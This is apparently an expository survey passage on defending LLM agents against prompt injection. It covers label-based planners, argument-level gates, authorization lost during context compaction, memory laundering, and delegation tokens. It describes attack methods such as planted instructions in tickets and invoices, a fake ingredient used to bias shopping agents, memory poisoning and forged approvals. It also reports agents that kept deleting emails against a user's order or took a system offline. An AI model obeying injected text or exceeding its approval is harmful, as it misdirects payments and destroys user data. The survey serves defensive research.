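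Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. In their tests across five models, 12.9% of attacks achieved their aim without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels. The 0.2% is low, but they also showed that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately can't secure any hierarchy of agents in which a tool returns untrusted text.

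Error messages can break the condition too. If a program fails, CaMeL's planner writes another one using the error message, which may depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages, but Garby and colleagues point out that this gives no formal guarantee. Their agent, Randori, tests its program on artificial data until it works, and only then runs it on real data.

Tool descriptions are also a risk, because a planner usually reads them first. According to *SPA*, a system called ACE plans with abstract tools, so its planner never sees the names or descriptions of the installed ones.

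### The cost in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Garby and colleagues report that two attacks succeeded in that evaluation. One replaced the contents of a file the user had told the agent to follow, an attack CaMeL's designers consider outside its scope. The other counted as a success because the agent quoted a hotel review.

Later reruns by other researchers found strong security but low task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when not under attack. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 49 of the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5.

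Garby and colleagues measured how much of CaMeL's loss in task completion came from its policies. Using GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. Across the two models they tested, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without policies and in none of 588 with them.

The benchmark is a weak test of labels, so this trade may not be as poor as it looks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a call that the user's task would never include, so a program written in advance was usually enough to stop it. The poisoned invoice needs no extra call, so only a check on the values would stop it.

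Newer systems complete more tasks. Each row below compares two designs within one experiment, but the experiments use different models and tasks, so results can't be compared across rows.

| Experiment | Earlier design | Newer design |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | CaMeL: 29.9% | SecureClaw: 60.8% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL: 37.5% | Randori: 75% |
| Kolluri and colleagues, o3-mini, no human help | FIDES: 50.1% | Prudentia: 59.1% |
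| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | FIDES policy: 33.2% | Policy on the origin of data: 62.5% |

FIDES, another labelling system from 2025, lets its planner open a variable and read the untrusted text inside, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted and the planner loses access to sensitive tools. Kolluri and colleagues' Prudentia runs on top of FIDES and gives the planner information about the labels and policies, so it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily.

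Randori completes more tasks by using endorsement, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines as letting less trusted data influence a protected decision. If a user asks Randori to pay the bill in a file, its program can endorse the file's contents for that payment. The planner writes the endorsement before it reads the file, so the file's contents can't affect what is endorsed. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75% of tasks with endorsement and 62.5% without it.

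Another approach sets a rule for each argument according to its role. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises a web page and emails the summary to the user's boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. With the three strongest models tested, the paper's system, PACT, blocked every attack and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of AgentDojo tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. The paper describes CaMeL as judging whole calls, but CaMeL's policies can also check a single argument, such as a password.

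PACT can get a value's origin wrong. It infers some values' origins by matching text or asking a language model, and on 20 real tools it identified the origin correctly 77.4% of the time. It uses the less trusted label when the origin is uncertain, but it could still mislabel an attacker's value as trusted and let it through. CaMeL's interpreter avoids this risk because it records each value's origin as the program runs.

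CaMeL's approach also lets software inspect the whole program before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a finite-state model and check it against rules about order, such as "never isolate a computer from the network before someone approves it". Their checker caught all seven unsafe programs in a security-operations test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They wrote the tests to go beyond what CaMeL's policies can express, so the result shows what the checker adds but doesn't measure how often CaMeL fails.

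### When the document decides the next step

A planner that can't read outside text can't do a job whose steps are in that text. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to fix failing tests. It can't know which file to change until it reads the error log, and each fix may produce a new error. In another of their examples, taken from AgentDojo, a user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack, but her username and the channels she needs are in a message from Bob.

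Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan or policy, according to research that Xiang and colleagues cite. Completion rates on the benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of how these systems would perform on open-ended work.

A program written entirely from trusted text can still let a document determine which tools are called. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner had not seen the file, so it wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool the instruction required. The file's instructions could therefore trigger any of the tools, and attacks succeeded when CaMeL's policies were off.

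Randori had a similar problem. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, and in both the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The label correctly recorded that the request came from the file, which the user had told the agent to use. Blocking all payments based on the file would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked payment of the genuine bill.

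For the packaging invoice, a label can show that the account number came from the invoice but not whether the invoice is genuine. The shop could compare the number with the one it stored when it first approved the supplier. A new supplier would have no stored number, so someone would have to confirm the account another way.

If no trusted record exists, the system can ask the user. Kolluri and colleagues compare two ways of asking, using an email that lists ten jobs. The user can approve each of the ten calls separately, or endorse the email once and let the agent complete the list. Endorsing the email saves nine interruptions, but if an attacker has added an eleventh job at the bottom, the user has to notice it in the text. Separate approvals would show that job as its own request, though the user may have stopped reading the requests by then.

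Xiang and colleagues argue that a language model will have to make some of these decisions. Instead of the raw document, they would show it a structured description of a proposed change to the plan and ask only whether the user's task justifies the change. This gives an attacker less room to write a persuasive story, but the attacker can still influence the decision because the proposed change may come from the attacker's text.

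### Value, effect and call in one record

An agent often needs just one fact from an untrusted document. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate, CXI, that lets such facts through one at a time. Suppose a coding agent reads a test log that names the file where a test failed. Trusted code checks that the path is valid and within the permitted part of the project, then releases it for the `file_path` field of one call. The same log can't fill in `approval_state`, even if it contains the word "approved". The agent may quote the log in a comment, but the quoted text is still untrusted when another agent reads it.

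Before an action runs, CXI requires authority for three things:

- **Fields.** Every value that selects or directs the action must come from a trusted source or from a release for that exact field.
- **Effect.** If the call contains a patch, a database command or something else that the receiving system will interpret, trusted code must have authorised its exact effect. For a patch, this includes the starting version of the project and the contents of each file before and after.
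- **Invocation.** The call must use up a permission to act at this point in the task. A ledger records when the permission has been spent, so a repeated call needs a new one.

All three refer to a single record of the action, called a manifest. For a manifest *m*,

Admit(*m*) ⇒ Fields(*m*) ∧ Effects(*m*) ∧ Invoke(*m*)

The gate refuses any action that has changed since authorisation, because the action no longer matches the manifest. An attacker therefore can't combine an approval for one patch with the contents of another.

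CXI tracks what influenced a choice as well as where its text came from. The name `issue_refund` comes from the shop's own list of tools, but if a ticket led the model to choose that tool, CXI treats the choice as untrusted. To prevent this influence, CXI has a model write each protected field separately, using only trusted text and values released for that field. Because the trusted-text condition applies to single fields, another part of the system can still read the untrusted document.

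Santos-Grueiro tested the system on AgentDojo and on a set of coding tasks. He counted an escape if an unauthorised value, effect or call took effect, and observed none in the protected runs of either test.

The AgentDojo test ran 720 episodes across six defence conditions, and 199 of those episodes completed the task safely. That total covers all six conditions, so it doesn't show how many tasks CXI would complete. The conditions that checked exact effects permitted 204 actions.

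The coding test is more informative. Of 400 episodes, 231 ended in safe completion, and the other 169 failed for these reasons:

| Reason | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The software could not parse the model's output | 73 |
| The action had no authorisation for its effect | 61 |
| The action ran but did not complete the task | 35 |

Malformed output therefore caused more failures than missing authorisation. Models that follow the format more reliably could recover some of those 73 episodes without a change to the gate.

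The absence of escapes is good evidence that the gate's code works, but it doesn't show that the policies were right. If a policy authorised a harmful patch, the patch would not count as an escape. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that overly broad checks, or a route that bypasses the gate, would break the guarantee. His policies covered 149 fields across 24 kinds of action, and an initial audit found 18 problems, including effects that nobody had marked for checking. A later run of the audit had nine high-severity findings and nine medium-severity ones, none of which ruled out using the policies in the tests. A company writing its own policies would probably make similar mistakes, and Santos-Grueiro says they would still need review.

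He also used 20 attack cases to test whether CXI needed all its parts. A check on the origin of each argument stopped 12, and the full system stopped all 20. The simpler check only approximated systems such as PACT, and he chose the cases himself, so the results can't be used to rank CXI against them. They do show that an attacker can cause a call whose values are all acceptable, for example by making the agent repeat a call.

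### Ticket 4812 with labels

If the employee asks for a summary of ticket 4812, CaMeL's planner writes a program that reads the ticket, has the quarantined model summarise it, and displays the result. The program has no step that issues a refund, so the planted paragraph can't cause one, though it can still distort the summary.

If the employee asks the assistant to refund the duplicate charge, the program has to find the amount. Suppose the planner has the quarantined model take it from the ticket. The model returns $900 and ACCT-7730, and both values carry the label of the customer's text. A policy that requires them to come from the billing system refuses the call. The attacker gets nothing, but neither does a customer who really paid twice. A better program uses the billing system from the start:

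```
ticket  = read_ticket(4812)
charges = find_duplicate_charges(ticket.customer_number)
issue_refund(charges)
```

If the customer really did pay $42 twice, this program refunds $42 to the card that paid. The planted $900 never enters the call.

The program needs a separate label for each part of a ticket, because the shop's software wrote the customer number and the customer wrote the message. If the shop labelled the whole ticket as untrusted, everything the program looked up with the customer number would be untrusted too, and the policy would block the refund. Nikolaou and colleagues describe the same issue with calendar entries, whose descriptions may be trustworthy only if the user wrote them.

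"Resolve ticket 4812" is harder, because the program has to decide whether to pay at all. The planner might write:

```
if ask_quarantined_model("Do we owe a refund?", ticket.message):
    issue_refund(latest_charge(ticket.customer_number))
```

Suppose the customer paid $900 for a camera and received it. The planted paragraph causes the quarantined model to answer yes, and the shop refunds the $900. The attacker has influenced only whether the refund happens. The amount and the account both come from the billing system, so checking their labels doesn't reveal the attack.

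*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that for some plans, it isn't enough for labels to follow data but not a program's branches. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels whatever depends on a branch. In that mode, the refund would inherit the label of the customer's message, and a policy that requires a trusted decision would block it.

Strict mode would also refuse an honest customer's refund, unless the program based its decision on something more trustworthy than the message. It could check the billing record for a double payment, or the courier's tracking data for a lost parcel. But if a customer writes that the camera arrived with a cracked lens, the shop may have no other evidence, and the employee has to decide whether to believe the message.

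## What can an attacker still do when the context cannot be forged?

A customer who lies about a cracked lens doesn't have to forge anything. The customer did write the message, the billing record correctly shows a $900 camera, and the employee did ask the assistant to resolve the ticket. If the shop lets the assistant refund damaged goods, it can pay money it doesn't owe even when everything the gate reads is authentic.

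### Four kinds of integrity

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare an agent to a compiler, which has to translate a program without changing what the program does. An agent should likewise turn a request into actions without letting an attacker change the outcome. They call this intent-to-execution integrity and divide it into four properties:

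- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from the authenticated user. Indirect prompt injection violates this.
- Data-flow integrity: data reaches only permitted destinations. An agent violates this if planted text in a log file makes it include passwords in a bug report to a teammate.
- Judgement integrity: hostile text doesn't sway the agent's decisions. A reviewing agent violates this if it scores a paper too highly because the paper says leading experts admire it.
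- Tool integrity: each tool does what it declares and nothing else. An image generator violates this if it also copies the user's login keys to a remote server.

Qu and colleagues rated 11 defences by examining their designs, and none fully provided all four properties. CaMeL, for example, fully enforced instruction and data-flow integrity but not the other two. A few products for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs add-ons from strangers, addressed all four, but only with filters and rules that an attacker might get around.

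### An authorised choice that hostile text has biased

Judgement integrity has a formal definition. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the outside text the agent has to read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision. An attacker adds text δ that doesn't change the correct answer. The agent's decision must then stay the same:

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the agent makes no forbidden call. A seller truthfully states in a product listing that the product "does not contain blizyester", a substance that does not exist. A shopping agent that looks up blizyester finds web pages, planted by the seller, that link it to dementia. To protect the user, the agent ranks the seller's product above competitors that don't make the same claim.

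The experiment used lists of seven items, drawn from real listings for beauty products, supplements, jobs and rentals, and a simulated search that returned the planted text. Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more likely to rank the attacker's item in the top two in most categories, while GPT 5.4 and the Grok models generally ranked it no higher than usual. In a separate test, the Claude models often chose to search for the invented term.

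Most of the models could recognise an invented term when asked about it directly, but they almost never flagged the manipulation while ranking. Telling them to distrust unfamiliar terms wouldn't work well, because they were poor at distinguishing invented terms from real ones that had appeared since February 2026. When a model's explanation mentioned the invented term, the effect it described disagreed with the actual change in rank about 30% of the time. A gate that relies on the stated reason for a purchase could therefore be wrong about what influenced the purchase.

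Better context would close this gap only if a trusted source, such as an official register of ingredients, covered the disputed fact. Labels on the data would show that the warning came from the web, but most of what a shopping agent needs to read also comes from the web. A spending limit reduces the possible loss, and a right to return the product makes a bad choice reversible. Asking the buyer to confirm also helps if the buyer sees what led the agent to its choice and doesn't trust the same planted pages.

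### A trusted tool that does something else

Suppose the shop installs a plugin that tracks parcels. When the assistant calls it with a genuine tracking number, the plugin returns the correct delivery status but also copies the customer's address to an outside server. Nobody has influenced the model, and the gate correctly allowed a call that the employee wanted.

The harm comes from what the plugin does after the gate has allowed the call, so more information about the call wouldn't help. The remedy is to give the plugin less authority. For example, the shop could run it in a sandbox that can contact only the courier and can't open the customer database. This limits the damage, but Qu and colleagues point out that a sandbox can't stop harmful actions that its own permissions allow. Inspecting the plugin's code beforehand can also miss hidden behaviour.

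The risk is real for agents with open collections of add-ons. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that planted over 1,000 malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, and an audit of 42,447 add-ons in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. (A vulnerability can be an honest mistake, so the second figure doesn't measure malice.)

### Are the four properties enough?

Qu and colleagues argue that judgement, instruction, data-flow and tool integrity together cover every route an attacker could take. At every step, an agent either reasons, constructs an action or executes one, and an attacker would have to corrupt one of these operations. Judgement integrity protects the reasoning, instruction and data-flow integrity protect the choice of tool and its arguments, and tool integrity protects the execution.

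The customer's lie about the lens exposes a difficulty in the first step of that argument. If the correct answer depends on the actual camera, the lie doesn't change it, so the formula requires the agent to decide as if the customer had never lied. The agent can't guarantee that from the text alone, without seeing the lens. If the correct answer depends only on the message, the lie does change it, and the agent satisfies the formula by paying, so the property doesn't prevent the loss.

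The formula also does not detect bias that the agent acquired earlier. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes an attacker who posts comments on social media, knowing that personal agents summarise popular posts for their users every day. The attacker wants to plant an opinion in an agent's stored memory so that it affects a later answer on a different subject. By then the bias influences both *J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) and *J*(*q*, *d*), so the two can be equal even though both are wrong. To detect this, a test would have to compare the agent with a copy that had never read the comments. Keeping outside opinions out of long-term memory would be simpler.

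A third difficulty is that the argument covers only one step at a time. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) reports a case in which a basic request for a security check led an agent to change the firewall and shut down services until the whole system was offline. The request was ambiguous but harmless, and each call seemed justifiable on its own. In the shop, ten goodwill refunds of $40 could each look reasonable. Here the gate does need better context, in the form of a record of what the agent has already done, as well as a limit on the total. For firewall changes, it would also help to restore the old settings automatically unless a person confirms the new ones.

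Qu and colleagues present their property as an ideal that current systems don't meet, comparable to the correctness properties that researchers prove for small programs. It works well as a checklist for finding gaps in a defence, but it is less convincing as a proof that a system with all four properties would do what its user wanted, because an agent can trace an action to a genuine instruction and still have misunderstood it.

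### When software summarises the conversation

Instruction integrity also depends on the gate having access to what the user said, which is harder in long sessions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text. When a conversation approaches the limit, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier part, and the agent continues from the summary, a process developers call compaction.

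Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the software inserted the summary as a user message. A gate that derives its limits from the latest user message would therefore treat the model-written summary as the user's own words.

The researchers studied the consequences with Progent, which turns a request into a policy and checks tool calls against it. Progent normally writes one policy per session, which was too rigid for a series of requests. Agents completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request. The researchers used a new policy for each request, so their results don't apply to a policy that stays fixed.

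In one example, a user asks how much they spent in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer because the question doesn't justify one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as a new request and writes a policy that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

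Newer models usually recognise such an instruction. Two of them marked the attacker's account as suspect in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. They were much less likely to mark an account number that appeared as ordinary data. In another test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number and contained no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent.

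When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, the policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When GPT-5.5 wrote it, the policy allowed the payment in 59% of cases. Policies based on the user's own messages never allowed it. An agent running under the summary-based policies completed the transfer to the attacker in 33 of 80 trials.

A better summary can't solve this in general. Let *p*_L be the probability that a gate accepts an account number from a genuine notice, and *p*_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged notice. For any gate that sees the text without knowing who wrote each part, Fei and colleagues proved that

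*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

*P*_L and *P*_A are the distributions of the text the gate sees in the two cases. TV is their total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if it is always possible to tell them apart. If an attacker imitates genuine notices perfectly, the distance is 0, so the gate must accept forged numbers as often as real ones.

Their remedy gives the agent and the gate different inputs. The agent reads the summary, but the gate reads only the user's original messages:

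1. When a user message arrives, the software attaches an HMAC code, as in a macaroon, that covers the text, the session and a running number.
2. At compaction, trusted code copies these messages word for word and seals the complete list in order.
3. Before deriving a policy, the gate checks the codes, the order and the number of messages. If anything is wrong, it permits no calls.

The codes stop an attacker from inventing a message, the order check stops them from replaying an old one, and the count reveals a missing message, such as a cancellation.

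In 40 attacked sessions without this protection, seven attacks succeeded and the agent completed nine of the users' tasks. With the protection, no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary. The agent completed 13 tasks, or 19 if the software presented the summary as tool output instead of a user message. It completed 27 in sessions without compaction, so using the summary still reduced the number of tasks it completed. Fei and colleagues also tried eight ways of attacking the gate itself, and none got the attacker's text into the gate's input.

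Better context closes this gap for anything the user has stated. It doesn't help if the user says "pay the account in the notice", unless something else authenticates the notice. The tests also replayed benchmark sessions rather than running the gate in a product in daily use. OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex in October, when its reviewer began attributing summaries to the assistant. The researchers' own version of that approach, a filter, worked as well as their gate within one running program, but it accepted old messages that an attacker had replayed through a file the agent could edit.

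### Permissions that change in memory

A summary can also drop a restriction when no attacker is involved. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and do nothing until she approved. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote in a post that Willison quoted. The agent kept deleting emails while she told it to stop. She reportedly had to shut it down from the computer that hosted it (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026).

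Keeping her exact words would have helped only if a gate had enforced them. Having the email software require her click before each batch of deletions would be more dependable, because it would work whatever the agent remembered. Moving the messages to a folder from which she could restore them would have made the mistake easy to undo.

Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, measured how often such errors arise in ordinary record-keeping. Seven models kept notes on who could approve purchases, system changes and trades, and two others acted on the notes. In one case, a buyer had permission to order lunches and coffee from a supplier, and a later message limited the permission to lunches. A purchasing record then listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model updating the notes treated this record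 as a new permission, and the agent acting on the notes ordered the refreshments.

When models updated structured notes a piece at a time, the notes wrongly permitted up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. The acting models acted on these false permissions in 99.0% of trials. With corrected notes, they took an unauthorised action in only 1 of 390 trials, so choosing a more careful acting model would have made little difference.

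One repair, discarding any permission that cited a person without authority to grant it, cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3% but also cut legitimate ones from 93.1% to 53.2%. Another, rebuilding the notes from the full history every three updates, cut unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3% without blocking more legitimate work. But it used up to three times as much input, and errors could return as soon as the model made further updates. Cerruti and colleagues used invented cases, so real rates may differ. Still, the results support keeping permissions in a database that the agent can read but not change, and that ordinary code updates when an authorised person grants or withdraws a permission.

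### When one agent instructs another

The same loss can happen when an agent passes work to another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happened to restrictions at these handoffs. After several rounds of condensing, 97.2% of the restrictions no longer worked as restrictions, and agents took the forbidden action in 31.9% of trials. When the next agent received the original restrictions directly, all of them survived and no agent took the forbidden action. *MasDrift* (2026) states that a handoff may copy or narrow the user's authority but must never widen it, so an agent does not gain permission to make a payment by preparing it.

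An attacker can exploit a handoff more directly by forging an approval. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using a chain of four agents. A supervisor, which was ordinary code, passed each task to a researcher that retrieved documents, a validator that approved or rejected the task, and an executor that carried it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The software recorded changes to the database and files, and an attack counted as successful only if an unsafe action took effect.

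In the protected version, the executor required a signed, single-use token that named the task and its resources. It also looked up the action in a separate policy. The researchers ran 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks three times each, with two kinds of attack.

The first attack replaced the validator with a program that forged approvals. Every unsafe action took effect without protection, but none did with it, even though the attacker still fully controlled the validator. The second attack hid a false approval in a document. The validator never approved an unsafe task, but the false approval led it to reject about half the legitimate ones too. Removing the false claims before the validator read them lowered that share to 7.4%. The validator then approved a few unsafe tasks, but the executor's checks stopped them.

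Safin and colleagues also gave the forging program the key for signing tokens, then turned off one check at a time. The policy check alone stopped everything, while the token check alone stopped nothing because the attacker could sign anything. Signatures still block an attacker who doesn't have the key, but a valid signature only identifies who held the key and doesn't establish that the action was permissible. The company should keep the key away from the agents and still check each action separately.

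The perfect result needs some caution. One version of the policy copied the labels that the researchers used for scoring. They wrote a second version without those labels, but it matched the labels on all 60 tasks. Both versions therefore excluded every unsafe task, and the experiment didn't test an attacker who wanted something the policy allowed. It also used only one model and compared the two checks in a single run.

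### Passing on less authority

Few agent systems provide such checks without extra work. *Delegation Without Trust* sets out eight requirements for agents that delegate: tracing authority back to a person, narrowing it at each handoff, tying credentials to one holder, limiting their lifetime, replacing keys, withdrawing permission, keeping a tamper-evident log, and making every decision outside the model. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular frameworks, met none of these requirements by default.

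The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, did better. Its tokens are short-lived and work only with the server they name, but it cannot narrow authority from one agent to the next. The evidence for LangGraph came from running it with a scripted agent, and the rest from reading code and specifications. The paper also found that no single identity or delegation standard met all eight requirements, although several could work together.

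The researchers Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that issues a narrower token at each handoff and checks every call. In 2,000 simulated delegations, an attacker who controlled the second agent could reach an average of 1.5 out of 8,100 actions, compared with all 8,100 under an ordinary shared credential. They also found that a stolen token still worked if the thief could impersonate the agent it belonged to. The simulation involved no live model, and both researchers have an interest in the result because their company, VotalAI, sells a product based on the same principles.

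The paper reports that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks, but an attacker who controls the agent can still misuse the one or two actions that remain available.

Other designs limit how often and how long an agent can use such an action. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a token for one action on one resource has a budget of calls *b*, an expiry time *e* and a number *d* of further handoffs it allows. An agent that passes it on can issue only a token for the same action and resource, with

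*b*′ ≤ *b*,  *e*′ ≤ *e*,  *d*′ < *d*

The last condition means every chain must end. The first condition compares each new token only with its parent, so the gate would also need a shared count to prevent two agents from each using the full budget. The token also contains a declared intent, but signing the token doesn't make that intent true. *DelegateGuard* (2026) similarly only lets grants narrow, and withdrawing a grant also ends every grant derived from it.

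The shop could issue a token that allows one refund of one purchase, the camera. This would limit the customer's gain to $900, but that is the amount the customer wanted. Asking the employee to confirm adds little if the employee has only the same message to judge by. The shop would do better to hold the refund until the customer has returned the camera and someone has looked at the lens.
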